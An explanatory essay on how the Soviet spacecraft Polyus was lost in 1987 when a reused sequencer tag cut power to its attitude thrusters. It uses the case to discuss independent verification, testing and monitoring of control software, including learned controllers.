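# The 1987 loss of Polyus and the independent checking of control software, from spacecraft to learned controllers

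## How a spacecraft is turned, and how the logic that turns it is checked

Control software determines when a machine fires a thruster, turns a wheel or opens a valve. An error in it can destroy a vehicle whose parts all work, so engineers try not to rely on the designers' own confidence. Other people read the design, test crews run the software on the ground, and some vehicles carry a second device that monitors the controller. A small oversight in this checking led to the loss of the Soviet spacecraft Polyus, which fell into the Pacific in May 1987 because one timed command also cut the power to its thrusters. The same checking now has to cover controllers that are trained on data instead of written line by line.

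### Two pushes for every turn

A spacecraft's attitude is its orientation in space. Its angular rate is how fast that orientation changes, usually measured in degrees per second. Attitude control means turning the vehicle to a chosen orientation and holding it there. NASA's *Onboard Systems*, a chapter in an introduction to spaceflight, lists the reasons for controlling attitude: antennas have to face Earth, instruments need steady aim, sunlight and shadow heat and cool the craft, and engine burns have to go in the right direction. Pointing errors are most serious during engine burns, because the vehicle's orientation determines the direction of thrust. A vehicle that fires its engine while facing backwards loses the speed it needed to gain.

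A spacecraft needs a torque, or twisting force, to start turning. It can get one from thrusters, which are small rockets mounted well away from its centre of mass. *Space Vehicle Control Systems*, a textbook chapter, describes firing two thrusters on opposite sides of the vehicle so that their forces combine to turn it. For a vehicle that starts at rest, $T = I\alpha$, where $T$ is the torque, $I$ is the moment of inertia (a measure of how much mass the vehicle has and how far that mass lies from the axis of rotation) and $\alpha$ is the angular acceleration, the rate at which the turn speeds up. When $T$ is zero, $\alpha$ is also zero, so a vehicle that is already turning keeps turning at the same rate. Almost no drag acts on a spacecraft, so every turn takes one torque to start and an opposite torque to stop.

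In *Attitude Determination and Control Systems*, Starin and Eterno calculate how to turn FireSat II, a small satellite they made up for teaching, by 180 degrees at one degree per second. With a moment of inertia of 40 kg·m², the satellite has an angular momentum of about 0.7 N·m·s at that rate. A 5-newton thruster half a metre from the centre of mass produces a torque of 2.5 N·m, so it must fire for roughly 0.3 seconds (0.7 divided by 2.5). The satellite then coasts for about three minutes with its thrusters off, and another 0.3 seconds of firing in the opposite direction stops the turn. For a turn of 30 degrees in a minute, they allow three seconds to speed up, 54 to coast and three to slow down.

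Without the second burn, the satellite reaches its target attitude on time but keeps turning at one degree per second, and three minutes later it faces the way it began. Sunlight, the thin upper atmosphere, and the Earth's gravity and magnetic field all exert slight torques, but the largest of these on FireSat II in routine operation is only about 0.00002 N·m. Even if a torque of that size opposed the turn steadily, which it would not, it would take about nine hours to stop the satellite.

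A healthy spacecraft hardly uses its thrusters during the coast, so for most of a turn it looks much the same from the ground as one whose thrusters have failed.

### Controller, sequencer and power

Three kinds of equipment have to cooperate to deliver those two pushes, and they do quite different jobs.

A feedback controller measures what the vehicle is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and issues a correction. *Space Vehicle Control Systems* uses a thermostat as its first example. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, the thermostat compares it with the dial setting, and the furnace turns on or off. On a spacecraft, gyroscopes and star or Sun sensors replace the thermometer, and thrusters can replace the furnace. The difference between the measured and desired attitude is the error signal. The controller has to track angular rate as well as this error, or it will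 brake too late, just as a driver approaching a stop sign has to know the car's speed as well as its distance from the line.

Holding a spacecraft still takes the same kind of control as turning it, but with smaller movements. The controller allows a small range of error, called the deadband, and thrusters nudge the craft back and forth within it. According to NASA, the two Voyager probes have held their attitude this way since 1977, and by December 2012 they had used about three-fourths of their 100 kg of propellant.

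A sequencer is a simpler onboard device that issues commands at preset times. A kitchen timer set to switch the oven off at seven is a sequencer, and it will do so whether or not the chicken is done. Control engineers call this open-loop operation, meaning that no measurement feeds back into the command. Spacecraft need sequencers because many events have to happen in a fixed order (covers come off, then antennas unfold, then an engine fires). The signal a sequencer sends at such a moment is a timing tag, and designers can wire or program several units to act on the same one. This saves equipment, but anyone who changes what happens at a given tag has to know about everything else that acts on it.

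The power circuits come last in the chain and get the least attention. They turn the controller's signal into a current strong enough to open a propellant valve, and they have to do it fast. Starin and Eterno give the example of a 50-newton thruster on a one-metre arm, which can fire for no more than 20 milliseconds at a time if it is to set the vehicle's angular momentum to within 1 N·m·s. To drive valves that quickly, engineers often have to develop special electronics cards for the mission. Starin and Eterno also list the power subsystem among the things attitude control depends on.

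If the power to those valve circuits goes off during the coast, the gyroscopes still measure the turn, and the controller still computes the right braking push and sends the command at the right moment. But the valve stays shut, so the vehicle keeps turning. The control code has no fault, so reading it line by line would not reveal the problem.

Engineers sometimes cut power to an actuator on purpose. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) calls this kind of measure an inhibit, a design feature that prevents the operation of a function. An inhibit on a fuelled spacecraft's thrusters, for example, can protect technicians working beside it. But whether cutting power is safe depends on when it happens, just as losing steering assistance is harmless in a parked car but can be dangerous halfway round a bend.

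### What counts as a check

A specification is a written statement of what a system must and must not do, exact enough to test against. An example is "The oven must hold 180 °C to within five degrees and must not heat with its door open", whereas "the oven should bake well" is too vague to test. Prohibitions are easy to neglect, because testing that a switch does its job will not ordinarily reveal that it also does something else. NASA has its independent checkers compare code with requirements partly to find behaviours that are not in the requirements.

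Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, such as by comparing an oven's dial with a thermometer inside it. Validation is checking that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real purpose. An oven that holds its temperature perfectly still fails validation if the family's roasting tin does not fit. NASA's summary, taken from an earlier edition of an IEEE standard, is that verification ensures "you built it right" and validation ensures "you built the right thing".

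IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published the current edition of that standard in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The 1986 original dealt with plans for checking software. The current edition keeps the same pair of questions and applies them to systems, software and hardware, including the interfaces between them. Interfaces matter because a control program and a power circuit can each meet its own specification and still fail when they are used together.

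An end-to-end test is the most direct way to look for that kind of failure. It runs the complete system through the whole planned sequence, in real time where timing matters. For a home heating system, this would mean setting the timer for six in the morning and checking the radiators then. Testing the timer, boiler and pump one by one in the afternoon would not show that the timer also switches off the pump at six.

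Independent verification is verification by people, tools or devices that do not share the developer's assumptions. For example, a used-car buyer might pay a mechanic with no tie to the seller to inspect the car. Common-cause failure can undermine this independence. It occurs when one cause defeats several supposedly separate parts or checks, as when a blown fuse cuts power to two smoke alarms on the same mains circuit. Checks can fail this way too. Two people who measure a window with the same stretched tape will get the same wrong width.

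### On paper, on the ground, in operation

The earliest check is a review on paper. NASA defines a peer review as an examination of a software product for anomalies, including departures from standards and specifications. Reviewers can consider situations that no one could stage in a test hall, and they can do so before the developers freeze the design, while changes still cost less. However, they cannot notice a conflict between two documents if each reviewer has read only one.

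A ground test runs the software instead of relying on people to read it. It can expose problems that no reader imagined, but only under the conditions that the testers set up. NASA therefore expects test plans to cover faults and other abnormal conditions as well as normal operation, and expects the independent team to run its own test of every software requirement that traces to a hazard. A large spacecraft cannot rotate freely inside a building, so testers usually have to simulate the motion, and any error in the simulator carries over into the test.

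Finally, the logic can be checked in operation. NASA defines a monitor broadly, as a software tool or hardware device that runs alongside a system and supervises, records, analyses or verifies what it does. A flight recorder would fit that definition, but it can't prevent an accident. Run-time assurance goes further, with a monitor that is simpler than the controller and overrides it before it crosses a stated limit. Many cars have a similar system, electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when the car begins to skid, regardless of how the driver is using the pedals.

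A monitor is the only one of these checks still running when something unforeseen happens, which is a large advantage. But someone must have specified the limit beforehand, and the override needs a working path to the actuators. If the monitor depends on the same failed thrusters as the controller, it can report a spin but can't stop it.

### Kinds of independence

NASA distinguishes between several arrangements that are called "independent". The definition it uses, from a vocabulary that IEEE publishes with two international standards bodies, requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers.

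Technical independence means that the people doing the analysis took no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem. NASA argues that a different perspective catches subtle errors that developers overlook because they are absorbed in building the system. Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a different organisation from the developers and the programme's managers. They choose which parts to examine, by what methods and on what schedule, and they can submit findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that a group outside the development organisation, though not necessarily the checkers themselves, controls the checking budget, so that the developers cannot cut off the checkers' funding.

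Only technical independence directly affects whether a checker will see a fault. Managerial and financial independence protect the checker's freedom to look and to report, which matters a great deal when a launch date is close, but a well-funded outside team can still make the same mistake as the developers. This can happen under NASA's own procedure, because the independent team typically builds its understanding from the project's concept studies, operations concepts and requirements. If those documents contain an error, or all omit a relevant fact, separate offices and budgets will not fix the problem. Validation should in principle catch a bad requirement, but a missing one is harder to catch.

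NASA requires independent verification and validation of software only for its Category 1 projects, Category 2 projects whose payloads fall in risk Class A or B, and any others that a senior official selects. Even on these projects, NASA accepts that no team can examine every aspect of the software, so it has the checkers concentrate on the parts they judge riskiest. This seems unavoidable, but it means that a fault in something everyone considers routine is more likely to get through.

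### Learned is one question, specified is another

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation rather than from hand-written rules. It is usually a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, scores the results, and adjusts the numbers to improve the scores. To train a network to turn a spacecraft, an engineer might run it through thousands of simulated turns and score it on how quickly it reaches the target attitude and how little propellant it uses. The trained network may fly very well, but it will not contain a line such as "start braking at twelve degrees" for a reviewer to find.

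Whether a controller is learned is a separate question from whether anyone has written down what it must do, though people often confuse the two. The network just described could be required to settle the spacecraft within one degree of its target inside five minutes and never turn it faster than two degrees per second. It would then be both learned and specified, and a tester who knew nothing about its insides could still tell when it failed. A program that picks "music for a relaxed evening" can be hand-written but unspecified. Anyone can read every line of it, but no one can say exactly which song would be a mistake. A chatbot whose makers want it to be helpful and tactful is learned and mostly unspecified.

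Learning mainly weakens review on paper, because a reader can learn far less from the numbers inside a network than from written rules. Tests and monitors can still be used much as before, although testers have to work harder to cover the situations in which a network might behave oddly. A missing specification weakens all the checks, because reviewers and testers have nothing definite to compare the behaviour with, and a monitor cannot enforce a limit that nobody has stated. More testing does not solve this, because people have not agreed on which results count as failures.

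A system can also be partly specified. The makers of a chatbot can state exactly that it must never reveal a customer's card number, even if they cannot define tact as exactly. A spacecraft's specification can have gaps even when engineers wrote every rule by hand, typically where two units meet and each design team assumed the other had covered the connection.

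## The flight of Polyus and the command that ended it

The gap that destroyed Polyus, 52 minutes after its launch on 15 May 1987, lay between a timing program and an older logic unit.

### A spacecraft mounted backwards

Polyus, Russian for "pole", was the public name of Skif-DM, a test version of a military station called Skif. The Soviet Union planned to arm Skif with a laser and use it to destroy satellites in low orbits. Skif-DM flew on a new heavy rocket, Energia, whose first payload was supposed to be the Buran space shuttle. *Barbarian in space*, a history of the programme in The Space Review, reports that Buran fell behind schedule, and in 1985 the rocket's designers considered launching a dummy instead. A week later the responsible minister, Oleg Baklanov, told the engineers that the payload had to operate in orbit for a week. Within another week the requirement had grown to a month.

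Polyus was a black cylinder 37 metres long and 4.1 metres across, with a mass of about 80 tonnes. It carried equipment for tracking targets and venting gas, but not the main laser.

The fullest source on what went wrong is *Skif*, an unsigned article in rough English that reproduces long extracts from the official conclusion on the flight. It gives five years as the usual development time for a new Soviet spacecraft. Polyus went from first idea to finished compartments in about one year, so its designers took instruments, mechanisms and drawings from other vehicles wherever they could. The most important thing they borrowed was the service block, a 20-tonne section that held the control system, the power supply and all the engines. The block had four main engines, 20 thrusters for turning and steadying the craft, and 16 more for fine control. It was a slightly modified TKS, a supply ship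 for space stations that had already flown several times under the name Kosmos.

The TKS is also the reason Polyus flew backwards. *Mir Hardware Heritage*, a NASA reference work (Portree, 1995), explains that a TKS rode its Proton rocket with its engines pointing up. This put the crew capsule at the top, where the escape system could pull it clear in an emergency. Polyus had no crew capsule, but its service block kept the same orientation, so the spacecraft was mounted on the side of Energia with its engines facing forwards.

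This mattered because Energia released Polyus slightly short of orbital speed, which let the empty core stage fall into the Pacific but left Polyus to gain the rest of its speed with its own engines. At separation, its path had a high point 155 km above the Earth's surface and a low point 15 km below it, so Polyus would fall back to Earth unless it sped up near the high point. To do that it needed its engines at the back, so it first had to turn end over end through 180 degrees. It also had to roll 90 degrees about its long axis, which *Skif* attributes to peculiarities in the control system.

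### The plan and the flight

The official plan scheduled each step to the second. A short anonymous chronology, *1987-U01*, agrees with *Skif* on when the main events took place, and both put the fall into the Pacific at 3,127 seconds.

| Seconds after lift-off | Plan | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| 460 | Polyus separates from Energia | Separation goes well, at an altitude of 110 km |
| 511 | Thrusters start the turn, which should take 200 seconds | The turn starts about a second late |
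| 568 | Covers come off the side blocks and the gas exhaust | The covers come off and the thrusters lose power |
| 711 | The turn ends | Polyus keeps turning |
| 925 | Main engines fire for 384 seconds and add 87 m/s | The engines fire while Polyus is still turning |
| 2,220 | Solar panels start to open | The panels probably open |
| 3,127 | Polyus coasts towards its second burn | Polyus falls into the Pacific |
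| 3,605 | Main engines fire for 172 seconds and add 40 m/s | |

The first burn should have put Polyus into an orbit of 155 by 280 km, which would at least have kept it from falling straight back. The second burn, half a revolution later, should have made the orbit circular at 280 km.

Polyus appeared to separate normally. Sixteen small solid-fuel motors pushed it clear of the rocket, and one more cancelled a slow roll of 0.1 degrees per second. Polyus then began its turn. The fairing at the bottom of the spacecraft came off as planned at 565 seconds, and the sequencer sent its next tag three seconds later.

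### One tag, two effects

The sequencer on Polyus was a program-time device called the PVU-2SK. Its command at 568 seconds ejected the covers of the gas exhaust and of the side blocks, which held the targets, as intended. But when the command reached a logic unit called the 11M831-22M, the unit also disconnected the power amplifiers that fed the attitude thrusters.

The connection came from the TKS, which appears in the official conclusion under its index, 11F72. On that vehicle, the same tag opened the solar panels and blocked the attitude thrusters at the same time. The published extracts do not explain the block, but a likely reason is that a thruster firing could shake and damage a half-open panel. If so, the block was an inhibit of the kind NASA's standard describes, and a sensible one for the TKS.

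On Polyus the panels had to stay folded until long after the first burn, so NPO Elektropribor, the organisation that developed the control system, reused the old tag to eject the covers. Its engineers overlooked the connection in the logic unit's circuits, which still blocked the thrusters whenever the tag arrived and kept them blocked throughout the first burn. Engineers at KB Salyut, the design bureau responsible for Polyus, also missed the connection when they analysed Elektropribor's functional diagrams, and ground testing did not reveal it.

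The power went off 57 seconds after the planned start of the turn, when the thrusters had set Polyus turning but had not yet stopped it, so it kept rotating. If the same tag had arrived before the turn, Polyus would have stayed engines-forward, and its main engines would have slowed it down. If the tag had arrived after the turn, Polyus would have been pointing the right way and almost still, and the burn might have succeeded, provided the main engines did not push the craft too far off line.

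This made little visible difference for more than two minutes, because the spacecraft was supposed to be turning anyway. It should have stopped at about 711 seconds, but it kept turning. The sequencer ran open-loop, so it carried on with the rest of the programme. The antennas opened, the covers came off the infrared sensors that Polyus used to find the vertical, and the main engines fired at the high point of the path.

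Staff at a ground station on the Yenisei did not notice the loss at first. They began tracking when Polyus was due on its second orbit and received a steady signal, but then learned that Polyus had not completed its first. Their antenna, which covered a very wide area of sky, had picked up another spacecraft.

### How the conclusion became public

Investigators at Baikonur, the launch site, identified the cause almost immediately, but it took years to reach the public. In 1987 TASS, the Soviet news agency, attributed the loss only to "a failure of the on-board systems", in the English version that *The Polyus's flight* reproduces. Yuri Kornilov, the spacecraft's lead designer, wrote about Polyus in the Russian magazine *Zemlya i Vselennaya* in the summer of 1992. Portree's summary, based on a 1993 translation of that article, describes an attitude control failure that made the craft tumble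 end over end, but does not mention a tag or a logic unit.

The detailed history appeared in the 2000s. According to The Space Review, Konstantin Lantratov, a former press officer in the Russian space industry, pieced it together. He called it *Звёздные войны, которых не было* ("The Star Wars That Never Happened"), and the extracts in *Skif* appear to come from it. English readers therefore have translated excerpts, with gaps and at least one unfinished sentence.

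Even in this state, the conclusion is the best evidence about the cause in print in English. It identifies the units involved, what the tag did on the earlier spacecraft and which organisations missed the connection. The fault it describes would also make a spacecraft behave as Polyus did. Its judgments need more caution. The extracts do not show who signed the document or how it divided responsibility between Elektropribor and KB Salyut. Its authors also counted more than 80 per cent of the flight's tasks as accomplished, although the spacecraft never reached orbit. The figure is that high because many of the tasks concerned the launch itself.

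### How much speed a turning spacecraft gains

The investigators wrote that the main engines ran for their full 384 seconds while Polyus made about two complete end-over-end turns in pitch. The extracts do not include the speed this burn added, but a short calculation gives an estimate.

Assume that the thrust is steady and that the spacecraft turns at a steady rate. The engines then add the same amount of speed every second, but each time in a slightly different direction. Drawn head to tail as arrows, these small additions form an arc of a circle, and the length of the arc is the planned gain of 87 m/s. The actual gain is the straight line from one end of the arc to the other. If $a$ is the angle in radians through which the spacecraft turns during the burn, then

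$$\text{net gain} = \text{planned gain} \times \left|\frac{\sin(a/2)}{a/2}\right|.$$

If the spacecraft does not turn, the fraction is 1 and the spacecraft gains the full 87 m/s. If it makes two complete turns, $a$ is $4\pi$ and the sine of half that angle is zero. The arrows go round the circle twice and end where they began, so the burn adds no net velocity, although the engines have used all the propellant allotted to it.

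The plan allowed 200 seconds for half a turn, an average of 0.9 degrees per second, so a coast at about 1 degree per second is also a reasonable assumption. At that rate Polyus would have turned 384 degrees, or 6.70 radians, during the burn. The fraction is then 0.062 and the net gain about 5.4 m/s. Whether such a small push helped or hindered would depend on the exact rate, which the conclusion does not give.

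Two turns in 384 seconds require a rate of nearly 1.9 degrees per second, about twice the planned average. Polyus may have turned that fast in pitch if its roll took up part of the 200 seconds. The investigators may instead have counted turns from the start of the manoeuvre at 511 seconds. At 0.9 degrees per second, Polyus would have turned 718 degrees, almost exactly two turns, by the end of the burn at 1,309 seconds. The wording in *Skif* fits the first explanation better, but the choice hardly affects the outcome. For any steady rotation of at least one full turn during the burn, the formula gives no more than 22 per cent of the planned gain, or 19 m/s.

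The two burns together should have added 127 m/s. A spacecraft in a circular orbit at 280 km travels at about 7,740 m/s, so Polyus fell into the ocean because it was short of orbital speed by about 1.6 per cent. Near the high point of its path, each extra metre per second would have raised the low point, on the far side of the Earth, by about 3.4 km. Even a gain of 19 m/s would have raised the low point only from 15 km below sea level to about 50 km above it, where the air is far too thick to stay in orbit.

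### Other accounts of the loss

In most popular accounts, Polyus's engines drove it down. In *СУПЕРПУШКА* ("Supergun"), a 2003 Russian magazine article on epizodyspace.ru, Mikhail Zherdev writes that a software error made the station turn past 180 degrees and that its engines then fired in the wrong direction. In The Space Review's version, Polyus tumbled through two revolutions, stopped with its nose towards the Earth, and fired its engines, which sent it back into the atmosphere.

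The least believable part of this account is that Polyus stopped rotating. If it lacked the thruster power to stop at 180 degrees, it could not have stopped two turns later either, and the investigators described it as still rotating during the burn. Its engines therefore pushed in changing directions, and most of the effect cancelled out.

Polyus was already on a path back to Earth when its engines lit, so it would have come down without any braking. A full 87 m/s of braking would have changed where it fell. On a rough estimate, it would have landed two thousand kilometres or more short of Energia's core stage, which made no such burn. According to *Skif*, the two came down in the same part of the Pacific, as one would expect if the burn had almost no effect.

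Grondine (2001) gives a different account in *Polyus*, an entry in the online *Encyclopedia Astronautica*. In his version, the spacecraft turned 360 degrees, rolled, and fired its engines, which brought it down. He blames a faulty inertial guidance sensor, which measures the craft's motion. He writes that workers had stripped the sensor from an existing Kosmos spacecraft and that nobody had tested it adequately.

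The figure of 360 degrees may have some basis. At 0.9 degrees per second, Polyus would have turned about 373 degrees by the time its engines fired. The engines would then have pointed forwards again, almost as they had at separation, but only briefly.

The investigators identified a different fault from the bad sensor in Grondine's account, and recordings from the ground tests contained the same loss of amplifier power. A bad sensor is still plausible in principle, because a controller that misjudges how fast the craft is turning will brake at the wrong time. Grondine relied on an article by Kornilov, and warned that Kornilov was writing under secrecy rules and could have been imprisoned for ten years for breaking them. Grondine's entry also links Polyus to platforms for dropping nuclear warheads from orbit, which do not appear in The Space Review's longer history. His explanation may be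 a distorted version of the real one, since both involve something taken from an earlier Kosmos spacecraft and not properly tested in its new setting.

*Polyus / Skif-DM*, a page on a website about Buran and Energia, describes the opposite fault, in which the thrusters kept firing after Polyus had completed its half-turn. Thrusters that kept pushing the same way would have made the spacecraft spin faster and faster. If they had needed all 57 seconds before the fault to bring Polyus to 0.9 degrees per second, and had then kept firing until the main burn ended, Polyus would have made about 14 turns, far more than the investigators described. The page also dates the trouble from separation, when only one of 16 motors supposedly worked. This looks like a misreading of the record, in which all 16 separation motors fired and one further motor was enough to steady the craft.

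According to Portree's summary, Kornilov blamed the loss of Polyus on its backward mounting. This is partly fair, because without that mounting Polyus would not have been turning when the thrusters lost power. But the tag would still have left it without attitude thrusters during the burn. It might have drifted off course more slowly, or perhaps still reached orbit.

TASS's statement was uninformative, but unlike most of the later accounts it contained nothing about the cause that turned out to be wrong.

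### Whether it was a software error

Zherdev and The Space Review both call the cause a software error, and The Space Review calls it a tiny one. The term is arguably fair, because Elektropribor's engineers created the problem by changing the use of a tag in the timing program and could have avoided it in the same program by choosing a tag that did not block the thrusters.

However, the connection that cut the power was in the logic unit's circuits. Removing it would also have saved Polyus, without any change to the timing program. Both the program and the logic unit worked as designed. The program released the covers at the right second, and the logic unit blocked the thrusters as it was supposed to do on the TKS. The mistake was to combine the program's new use of the tag with circuits designed for its old use.

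"Interface error" is therefore a better description, and the term affects where an engineer would look for the fault. An engineer looking for a software error would find that the timing program's tag for ejecting the covers at 568 seconds was correct, and one checking the logic unit would find that it blocked the thrusters, as its TKS documents specified. To see the danger, an engineer had to compare the program with the circuit diagram and know that the spacecraft would be turning at 568 seconds.

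The flight's sequence diagram would not have helped much, because it included the release of the covers but not the loss of thruster power. A test that checked only whether the covers came off on time would have passed.

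## The checks that missed the Polyus fault

Engineers missed at least five chances to discover that the tag for the covers also cut the thrusters' power. Four are in the official conclusion quoted in *Skif*, and a fifth, the unread test records, comes from the article itself.

| Chance to find the fault | Who was responsible | Independent of Elektropribor? | What it needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
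| Choosing a new use for the tag | NPO Elektropribor | No | A list of every unit that acted on the tag |
| Reviewing the functional diagrams | KB Salyut | Partly: separate staff, but Elektropribor's diagrams | The logic unit's circuit diagram |
| Running the flight sequence in real time | NPO Elektropribor | No | About an hour on the Kharkov rig, with someone watching the thrusters |
| Reading the records of the integrated tests | Unclear | Unclear | Someone to decode them and compare them with the planned sequence |
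| Measuring amplifier power by telemetry | NPO Elektropribor | No | One more measurement, and someone able to act on it |

### Two readings of the drawings

Elektropribor's engineers had the first chance to catch the fault when they reassigned the old solar-panel tag to the covers. The published extracts do not show how they missed its connection to the thrusters. Perhaps nobody checked the logic unit's circuit diagrams, or somebody did but considered only the panels.

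KB Salyut was better placed to catch the fault because it knew the TKS. *Unmatched Soviet Inventions of its time*, a forum post by A.V. that largely repeats an online encyclopedia, lists the TKS among the vehicles KB Salyut had in production in 1985. Somebody in the bureau probably knew that opening the panels on a TKS blocked its thrusters.

However, the bureau's reviewers worked from functional diagrams that Elektropribor had drawn. A functional diagram normally describes what each unit does and which signals pass between units, whereas a circuit diagram shows the electrical connections. The investigators located the link in the circuits. Either Elektropribor had left it off the functional diagrams, in which case the reviewers could not have found it there, or it was on them and the reviewers overlooked it. The second explanation seems slightly more likely, because the investigators specifically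 noted that KB Salyut had failed to find the link, which would be an odd criticism if the diagrams did not show it.

In either case, the review was less independent than it looked, because the reviewers' understanding of the control system came from the people whose work they were checking. To check it more independently, they needed to see the circuit diagram or talk to a colleague who had worked on the TKS.

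### The run that Elektropribor skipped

Among the reasons for the loss, the investigators particularly stressed that Elektropribor had never run the complete flight sequence in real time on the integrated rig in Kharkov, a test bench for running the spacecraft's systems together.

The planned sequence, from lift-off to the end of the second burn, took only 3,777 seconds, or about 63 minutes. In a simulated run, the thrusters would have lost power in less than ten minutes. The spacecraft would still have been turning at the twelfth minute, by which time it should have stopped.

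The conclusion does not explain why the run had to be in real time, but the timing of the fault suggests a reason. Test crews often skip the waits between commands or test each operation separately. A crew could have tested the turn, reset the equipment, and then tested the release of the covers. Both tests would have passed, because the sequencer would not have sent the tag during the turn and nobody would have needed the thrusters during the release.

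The run would have needed the real logic unit or an exact copy of its circuits. If the engineers had simulated the unit from their own understanding of it, they would have built their mistake into the test. The real unit would have cut the power whatever the testers expected, so even a team that shared all of Elektropribor's assumptions would have had a good chance of finding the fault. Using the real unit partly makes up for a lack of independence among the testers.

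Nobody could have run the test anywhere else. The investigators went through the alternatives:

- The factory's integrated tests had become part of the preparations at the launch site, so the factory did not carry out a separate set.
- KB Salyut had possessed an integrated rig and an electrical copy of the spacecraft, but workers had taken both apart and used the equipment to complete the flight vehicle and the rig in Kharkov.
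- Baikonur had the spacecraft itself, but Elektropribor had not supplied the software needed for the run.

Grondine writes in his entry *Polyus* that test equipment reached the factory only after the spacecraft had left for Baikonur. This fits the account given here, though the entry's explanation of the loss is probably wrong.

Each of these decisions looks reasonable for a project short of parts and time. Stripping KB Salyut's rig, for example, helped to finish the spacecraft and gave Kharkov a better rig. But together the decisions left only one place that could run the whole sequence, and the organisation that had made the mistake controlled it. A second rig at KB Salyut would have let different people decide what to test, and the sequence could still have been tested there if a run was skipped on the other rig.

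### The records nobody decoded

The integrated tests of Polyus included the fatal combination, or at least enough of it to produce the fault, and recorders captured the power amplifiers switching off. According to *Skif*, nobody had time to decode the records because everyone was hurrying to launch.

This claim is a little less certain than the rest because it is not in the passages that *Skif* quotes from the conclusion. It is still quite believable, because the logic unit cut the power every time the tag arrived. Any test that sent the tag to the real unit, with the amplifiers on and a recorder connected, would have recorded the cut. If true, the claim might also help explain why the investigators found the cause almost immediately, although the flight telemetry had no reading of amplifier power.

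This statement and the investigators' account can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The investigators wrote that ground testing had not detected the fault because Elektropribor had skipped the real-time run. If the integrated tests exercised the commands without reproducing the flight, the amplifiers would have gone off when no thruster was supposed to fire, and only the records would have shown the problem.

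After decoding the records, a reader still had to recognise that the amplifiers should have stayed on. The easiest way was to compare the records with the planned sequence. Checking every recorded event against the sequence diagram would have revealed the loss of power, because it was not on the diagram. But a reader who checked only that the planned events had occurred would have found them all, and might well have passed the records as normal. The work was tedious but did not require any special insight into the control system.

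*Skif* does not date the tests, so it is unclear how long the records went unread. A.V. places integration and final testing at Baikonur between August 1986 and January 1987. If the records came from that period, there were at least three and a half months to decode them. If they came from the joint tests on the launch pad, which began in February, there may have been only weeks.

### What telemetry could have added

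The investigators cited a missing measurement as a separate reason for the loss. Elektropribor's control system sent no telemetry showing whether the thrusters' amplifiers had power.

The missing measurement differs from the other reasons because it could not have made the spacecraft turn. Having the measurement in flight might not have helped much. The main engines were due to fire 357 seconds after the power went off. Before then, someone on the ground would have had to notice the reading, work out what it meant and send a command to restore the power, if such a command existed. The published extracts do not mention one.

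Including amplifier power in the ordinary telemetry would probably have been more useful before launch, because test crews could have seen the power change on their displays during any test that sent the tag, without waiting for anyone to decode a recording. They would still have needed to know that the change was wrong, and a crew that thinks an indicator is irrelevant can ignore it for months. But many people would have had repeated chances to ask about the change.

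### The schedule

The skipped run and the unread records both invite the explanation that the project had no time. This is partly true.

Work on Polyus began in July 1985. A.V. writes that D. A. Polukhin, the head of KB Salyut, called his staff together that month and told them the minister, Baklanov, wanted the spacecraft by September 1986, about 14 months later. The ministry issued a detailed schedule on 19 August 1985. The Space Review, drawing on a Russian space encyclopedia published in 2015, reports that nobody involved believed in the 1986 date.

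Accounts differ on who wanted the more ambitious payload. In Air & Space's *Soviet Star Wars*, the engineers behind Skif saw the empty rocket as a chance to test some of their equipment early. In a later version of that history, in The Space Review, Baklanov told them that launching a dummy would be unworthy of the Soviet Union. The accounts could both be true, since the engineers may have proposed a modest test and then received an order for a much larger one. The difference still matters for judging responsibility, because in the first account the designers chose some of the risk themselves.

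Every Thursday, Baklanov or his deputy, O. N. Shishkin, held a meeting at the factory to put pressure on the heads of supplier firms who were slow or disagreed, and to discuss what help they needed. More than 70 firms worked on the project at one point. Many of the same people were also building Buran, but Yuri Kornilov, the lead designer, recalled that this was not an acceptable excuse for delay. "Everything took a back seat to meeting the deadlines assigned from the top", he wrote, as quoted in Air & Space.

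The compartments had reached Baikonur by July or August 1986, but the launch slipped by about eight months. The spacecraft and the launch site were both late. Builders had to turn a test stand into a working pad, and engineers had to convert the rocket for flight because it was originally meant only for ground firings. Engineers attached Polyus to the rocket on 3 February 1987. The two then stood on the pad, with Polyus fuelled, through snow, dust storms and temperatures from −27 to +30 °C, and were not ready to fly until the end of April.

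Lack of time therefore cannot fully explain the missing test. The eight-month delay was long enough to run a 63-minute sequence many times, and the Kharkov rig was separate from the flight vehicle, so the test could have run during work on the pad. Apparently nobody decided in those months that the run mattered. Preparing the rig would have taken much longer than the run itself, and the staff may have had no days to spare. Or nobody may have planned a long test because the launch always seemed to be a few weeks away.

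Managers could move the launch date when they saw a reason. On 8 May they postponed the launch from the 12th to the 15th so that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, would not be there if something went wrong. They told him there were technical problems. On launch day, the crew found a leaking pipe joint and spent five hours fixing it. They did not ignore problems they knew about, but the evidence of the amplifier problem was in a form nobody had read.

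### One cause or several

In one sense, a single wrong connection destroyed Polyus. Given the rest of the design and the flight plan, nothing else had to fail once Elektropribor had reassigned the tag and timed it to arrive during the turn.

But the fault made it into flight only because every check missed it. Elektropribor could have chosen another tag if KB Salyut had found the link on paper, if the Kharkov run had taken place, or if somebody had read the test records properly. Nothing on board delayed the main burn until the craft had stopped turning, either. Each of these omissions was necessary for the loss, assuming the corresponding check would have worked.

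Besides the software error, The Space Review blames compromises and shortcuts that had doomed the spacecraft before launch. The software error could be repaired, but the compromises and shortcuts came from how the ministry and its suppliers built the spacecraft.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has developed the second kind of explanation into a general theory, most fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that many accidents arise from interactions between parts that all work as their designers intended. Looking for a single failed part is a poor way to understand such accidents, and the "root cause" often depends on where the investigators stopped asking questions. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. An organisation has to identify the limits the system must stay within, assign people and equipment to enforce them, and set up feedback that shows when enforcement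 is failing.

Polyus fits this theory well. The limit would have been something like "the attitude thrusters must have power from the start of the turn to the end of the first burn". The published conclusion does not mention any such rule, or anyone responsible for it. Elektropribor controlled the tag, the logic unit's circuits and the main test, while KB Salyut depended on Elektropribor's drawings. The feedback that might have corrected them was missing from the telemetry or left undecoded in the records. The ministers had a weekly system of control, but the sources describe its purpose as keeping deliveries on time.

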